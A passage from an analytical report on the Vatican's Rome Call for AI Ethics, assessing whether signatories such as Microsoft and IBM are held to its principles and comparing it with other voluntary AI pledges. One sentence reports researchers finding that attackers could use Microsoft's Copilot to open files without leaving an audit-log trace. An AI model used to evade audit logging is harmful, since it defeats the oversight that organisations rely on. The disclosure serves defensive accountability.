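The Foundation's own main initiative in 2026 was an agreement with the University for Peace, a graduate institution with a UN mandate. The three-year agreement took effect on 1 February, and Ciucci presented it in Rome on 14 March, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026). It provides for postgraduate teaching, conferences, joint publications, and staff and student exchanges. Later addenda will set out the details of each programme. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between cultures and religions.

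The Foundation's announcement presents the Rome Call as "a concrete method of dialogue between different worlds", and not merely a statement of principles. Dialogue is a reasonable description of much of the Foundation's work, but it is a different aim from getting companies to comply with the principles. The agreement is for wider advocacy and education. As described, it includes no new duties for signatories and no study of their conduct.

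Paolo Benanti's invitation to a UNESCO roundtable on 2 September was also part of the RenAIssance Foundation's advocacy. He was to take part as its scientific director in a discussion of how AI agents could respect cultural diversity, according to the Foundation's *Paolo Benanti to join UNESCO roundtable on plural intelligences and agentic AI*.

The Academy was responsible for the other events, including those the Foundation publicized. On 25 May it held a conference with the consulting firm Deloitte Central Mediterranean on AI, work and population change, a much wider subject than the Rome Call. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) quotes Pegoraro as saying that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today". Qu spoke in the opening session, which gave one of the first signatories a chance to describe what it had done, but the Foundation's account does not include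 Qu's remarks.

The Academy also organized AI4Peace, a symposium on AI, conflict prevention and human rights, with the University for Peace's Rome office and the Pontifical Lateran University. The RenAIssance Foundation's *AI4Peace 2026* (2026) called for theoretical, empirical and applied research, with 500-word abstracts due by 24 May. It included no request for studies of how signatories apply the principles, though a researcher could presumably have proposed one. The symposium took place in Rome on 20–22 September. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reported that Ciucci, by then the Academy's chancellor, passed on good wishes from Pope Leo XIV.

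On 30 October the Academy and the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of AI, held a dialogue between Vatican officials and scientists. Leo XIV called for independent oversight at this meeting. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* names the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as participants. Russell said that the leading developers were trying to produce superhuman machines and urged a shift to systems "guaranteed to remain under control". That would be a much larger change than any the Rome Call requires. Catholic Culture's report does not mention the Rome Call or any company that has signed it, so the dialogue also belongs with the Academy's wider advocacy.

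The agreement of 16 November between the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace is the most closely connected to a signatory, because the Forum's president joined the Rome Call in 2023 through a representative. The Foundation's summary describes closer cooperation on the ethics of AI, centred on dialogue between religions. In June the two sides had discussed working together on research, education, leadership development and international dialogue. In May 2023 they had signed an earlier memorandum on ethical issues in research and development, according to Lokmat Times' *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life sign MoU* (2023). The relationship has lasted beyond a single ceremony, but the published descriptions concern joint projects and do not mention any review of how the Forum has kept its own commitments.

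### Recruiting and convening, but not supervising

Public evidence shows that the Foundation recruits signatories and brings people together, but not that it supervises anyone. To supervise signatories, the Foundation would at least need to collect information from them, compare it with the principles and respond to breaches, if only by removing an organization from the website. The Foundation's stated purposes and mission report describe none of these steps.

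The Foundation may do some of this work privately, for instance by asking a company to explain a troubling product. It could also have informal influence, since executives who have met the pope may not want to embarrass the Vatican. But outsiders cannot assess private conversations, and five officers with other duties could hardly examine the AI products of companies as large as Microsoft and Qualcomm without outside help.

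## What signatories report and who checks it

The joining requirements include reporting on initiatives, which a signatory could do on its own website even if the Foundation never asked for a report. Several signatories have published accounts of their work on AI ethics. Those that mention the Rome Call are short and general. Microsoft's account is the most detailed, but it follows the company's own principles rather than those of the Rome Call.

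### What signatories have published

The table compares the first-anniversary statements of FAO, Microsoft and IBM with Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

| Publication | Names the Rome Call | Links actions to the six principles | Figures on its AI work | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO statement, 2021 | Yes | No | None | None mentioned |
| Microsoft statement, 2021 | Yes | Mentions the principles, but no actions | None | None mentioned |
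| IBM statement, 2021 | Yes | Lists actions, but does not match them to principles | None | None mentioned |
| Microsoft report, 2026 | Not in the foreword, the key takeaways or the account of how Microsoft develops and releases AI | Uses Microsoft's own principles | Many, including nearly 2,500 product and feature reviews in a year | Outside firms and government institutes test some systems |

The table does not cover Cisco, Qualcomm or Salesforce, so it shows nothing about how the companies that joined later report.

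Signatories have also written about the Rome Call in news posts. In 2024, IBM Research described it as a document in which signatories "committed to pursue an ethical approach to AI development". "Committed" is stronger than the "desire" in the signed text, and because IBM chose that wording itself, it would find it hard to argue that it had promised less. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab wrote about the 2022 university summit. Such posts give the Rome Call visibility, another joining requirement, but they are a poor substitute for reports on how an organization uses AI.

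Microsoft's 2026 report is much more informative. Besides the product reviews, the company carried out more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", which could seriously affect someone's legal status, safety or human rights. One case study describes how a team tested an image generator, MAI-Image-1, and found that it could depict children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filters stricter, even though this blocked some harmless images. Microsoft also discloses that outside researchers found a way for attackers to use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. The company fixed the fault and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

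Microsoft breaks down its Sensitive Uses cases by technology and industry but not by outcome, so readers can't tell how many projects the reviewers stopped. In 2020, The Next Web cited Microsoft's claim that advice from its AI ethics committee had cut off "significant sales" as an example of how little companies disclose about their internal decisions.

Microsoft hired or worked with ten firms that specialize in AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the American and British government institutes for AI security. Outsiders therefore do scrutinize its systems, but Microsoft does not describe any of this work as a comparison with the Rome Call.

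The web edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists the company's principles as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These match the Rome Call's six principles almost one for one. Microsoft's are older, because the company used them to write the first version of its internal AI standard in 2019, the year before it signed. The work in the report is consistent with the Rome Call, but Microsoft might well have done all of it without signing.

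On a generous reading, the report meets the reporting requirement, which doesn't oblige signatories to mention the Rome Call. But anyone who wants to know how Microsoft has kept its promise to the Vatican has to match its actions to the six principles without the company's help.

### IBM's 2021 account in detail

In IBM's anniversary statement, Darío Gil said that work on AI ethics "permeates our entire company". He listed a centralized governance framework, risk assessment protocols, methods for developing trustworthy AI, education and training, research, and open source toolkits.

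The toolkits are the easiest to verify, since anyone can download open source software and test it. Outsiders can also read whatever research IBM publishes. Neither check would show whether IBM applies the tools and findings to its own products.

The governance framework and the risk assessments are harder to check. If IBM published its rules and the names of the people in charge, an outsider could confirm that the framework existed. To find out whether it had ever changed or stopped a product, the outsider would need records of decisions, or at least totals. Gil gave neither, and he did not say how many employees had taken the training or what it covered. Microsoft's 2026 report is more informative about training. It says that 99 percent of employees completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI, though this figure does not measure what they did afterwards.

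Crediting any of this work to the signature is even harder. Gil gave no dates, so the framework and the training could have existed before February 2020. IBM says it already had the same six principles. Gil himself presented IBM's belief in responsible AI as the reason it joined, not as a result of joining.

Better evidence of the signature's effect would be an internal policy that cited the Rome Call as its reason, or a change soon after the signing that IBM had not already planned. A comparison with similar companies that didn't sign would also help. The signature may have had an effect that outsiders can't see, for example if employees cited the promise to the Vatican when arguing against a project. But the 2021 statement is evidence only that IBM said it had an ethics programme.

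John Kelly had made a bolder claim at the signing. According to Kahn, he said IBM ensured that its clients used technology "in ways that better our human experience". To verify this, an outsider would need to know how IBM examined its clients and which ones it had turned away. Gil's list a year later includes nothing specific on clients. Kahn also reported that Microsoft promised never to sell facial recognition technology for government surveillance, which is far easier to test because a single contract would disprove it.

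### Signs of checking

There is no public evidence that anyone has checked a signatory's conduct against the Rome Call. There are no known published assessments, and no known cases of an applicant being refused or a signatory being questioned or removed. The organizers' "Join Us" page offers no way to complain about a signatory.

This doesn't prove that no checking takes place. There is probably no public assessment, because its organizers would want people to find it, and probably no complaints procedure, because one is of little use if nobody knows about it. But the Foundation could have rejected a company without the public learning of it, since neither would have much reason to announce it. The Foundation could also remove a signatory quietly, and outsiders would notice only if they compared old and new versions of the website's lists.

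In May 2026 the Vatican announced a commission on AI with representatives of four Vatican departments and three academies, including the Academy for Life, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). Its announced work includes policies on the use of AI within the Holy See and the promotion of dialogue. The announcement, as the news service quotes it, does not mention companies that have signed the Rome Call.

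Academic research has not tested signatories' compliance either. Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) came closest in *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics*. They traced the Rome Call through three stages, in which norms emerge, spread and become part of organizations' policies and routines. They concluded that Microsoft and IBM had contributed to the last stage through workshops, technology development and training. However, they cited the RenAIssance Foundation for this, relied only on public documents and tested no company's products or conduct.

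Some of the influence they attribute to the Rome Call is also doubtful. They cite an OECD document as evidence that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted the Call's principles, but the document dates from 2019, before the Rome Call existed. Their best example is Italy. They write that its government issued guidelines that follow the principles and promote independent audits. If so, a signatory has done something substantial, but they quote no passage in which Italy gives the Rome Call as its reason. They also consider it unrealistic to expect companies and countries to adopt such norms voluntarily without strict regulation.

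### How outsiders check other AI pledges

Other voluntary pledges have received more scrutiny. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company attacked its own systems to find weaknesses and whether it paid outsiders to report flaws in its AI. They then looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

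The average score was 53.3 percent. Microsoft scored 73.3 percent, IBM 53.3 percent and Salesforce 50 percent. Eleven companies, including IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on protecting model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. A company that had kept its promise could still score zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence of it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

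These scores do not measure compliance with the Rome Call and are weak evidence of its effects. Microsoft and IBM had signed it nearly five years before the cut-off date. Microsoft scored well and IBM's score was exactly average, but two companies are too few to show a pattern. Salesforce had not yet signed.

The study does show that outsiders can check a pledge without a company's permission or access to its systems. Doing the same for the Rome Call would be possible but harder. The White House commitments name some fairly definite actions, yet the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. Researchers working from the Rome Call's statement that "AI systems must be able to work reliably" would have to create most of the scoring standard themselves.

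Vague commitments also encourage generous scoring. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies with no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on labelling such content. A church or school that develops no AI could pass much of a Rome Call scorecard in the same way.

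The researchers recommended that companies report on their actions, perhaps six months after making a commitment, and say whether they had changed anything because of it. Such a report from IBM in 2020 would have settled most of the doubts about Gil's list.

It would be even simpler for the Foundation to write to five technology companies and publish their answers. On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied.

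The OECD runs a more formal reporting scheme for a code of conduct that came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which is separate from the Rome Call's meeting in Hiroshima. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which began in February 2025, organizations describe their practices in a standard format and the OECD publishes the reports online. The OECD received 25 reports in the first round and analysed them together. Its next analysis will include reports received by 1 September 2026. Microsoft and Salesforce were among the organizations in the first analysis, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

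The OECD calls the framework a "monitoring mechanism", which slightly overstates what it does. Organizations write their own reports, so the scheme makes their claims easier to compare but does not verify them. Microsoft, which reports under the framework, also contributed to version 2.0. Still, the scheme has a recipient, a format and a place of publication, and the Rome Call's reporting requirement has none of these. Microsoft and Salesforce could send the Foundation a copy of what they already give the OECD with almost no extra work.

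### Whether companies get credit too cheaply

Paglia said that signing would be costly for companies, but critics have seen it as an easy way to look responsible. The Next Web made this charge three days after the first signatures, discussing the Rome Call as part of what critics call "ethics washing", in which companies use vague promises to deflect criticism and avoid regulation. It argued that without legal enforcement, trusting Microsoft and IBM to follow the principles would be "an act of blind faith".

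The research director of AI and Faith, a group that studies AI from religious perspectives, compared the Rome Call with more than 30 other statements. In the group's *AI and Ethics*, the director objects that the Rome Call sets no consequences for signatories that violate a principle, and calls it incomplete without an accountability clause. The European Commission's expert group, by contrast, covered audits and redress for people harmed by AI. The director compares the six principles to the biblical commandment to do no work on the Sabbath, which does not define work. Jewish tradition later set out 39 categories of forbidden work, but nobody has published anything similar for the Rome Call.

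Kahn also mentioned that some computer scientists have the opposite complaint and find AI ethics charters too restrictive. Some prominent researchers worry that demanding explainable systems could delay useful AI in medicine. Such a delay would be a real drawback, but only for a company that acted on the explainability principle.

The Rome Call's defenders can reply that it was never meant to be an enforcement system. Its text describes it as "a step forward" in the search for a shared language and shared solutions, and AI and Faith's director credits it for admitting this. In the speeches on the Rome Call website, Paglia calls it "the first in a long series of initiatives". The three stages that Pakpahan and Ermansyah use also partly support this reply. If norms have to win wide acceptance before organizations build them into their routines, demanding audits in 2020 might have kept companies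 away.

A public promise can also give critics a standard to quote. On the day of the Rome Call's signing, Kahn noted that some of the Pentagon's work on Microsoft's cloud, such as targeted killings with drones, might conflict with the Vatican's principles.

But the reply was more convincing in 2020 than it is now. The Rome Call is nearly seven years old, and its organizers now tell the public that signatories "commit to follow" the principles. If it is still mainly a conversation, companies deserve credit for taking part, but much less than they would deserve for having trustworthy AI.

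### Pope Leo XIV on oversight

Pope Leo XIV has argued several times that ethical principles are not enough by themselves. In September 2025 he told the Pontifical Academy of Theology, which is separate from the Academy for Life, that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI was insufficient. He wanted ethics to rest on an understanding of what a human being is. In May 2026 the theology academy's president, Bishop Antonio Staglianò, told reporters that profit-driven technology giants would "manipulate" a code of ethics and "bypass it", according to Catholic News Service. He was speaking of codes in general and did not name the Rome Call.

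That month *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's (2026) encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI and the human person, called for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that accepts its responsibilities. Leo repeated the passage in an address to Catholic legislators on 21 August and told them to guide innovation without hindering it (Holy See, 2026). He also demanded transparency and accountability from AI developers, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*.

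In his address of 30 October, Leo XIV described the need for effective institutions as perhaps the most urgent challenge. He said oversight should enable people to examine decisions about how AI is developed and used, contest them if necessary, and obtain suitable remedies for harm.

Leo's passages on oversight in the encyclical and the October address are about AI in general and do not name the Rome Call, so they are not judgments of it. The measures he proposes depend mostly on legislators and international institutions. Still, he gave the October address at the Academy's own meeting, and someone harmed by a signatory's AI system cannot use the Rome Call to have a decision examined or to obtain a remedy.
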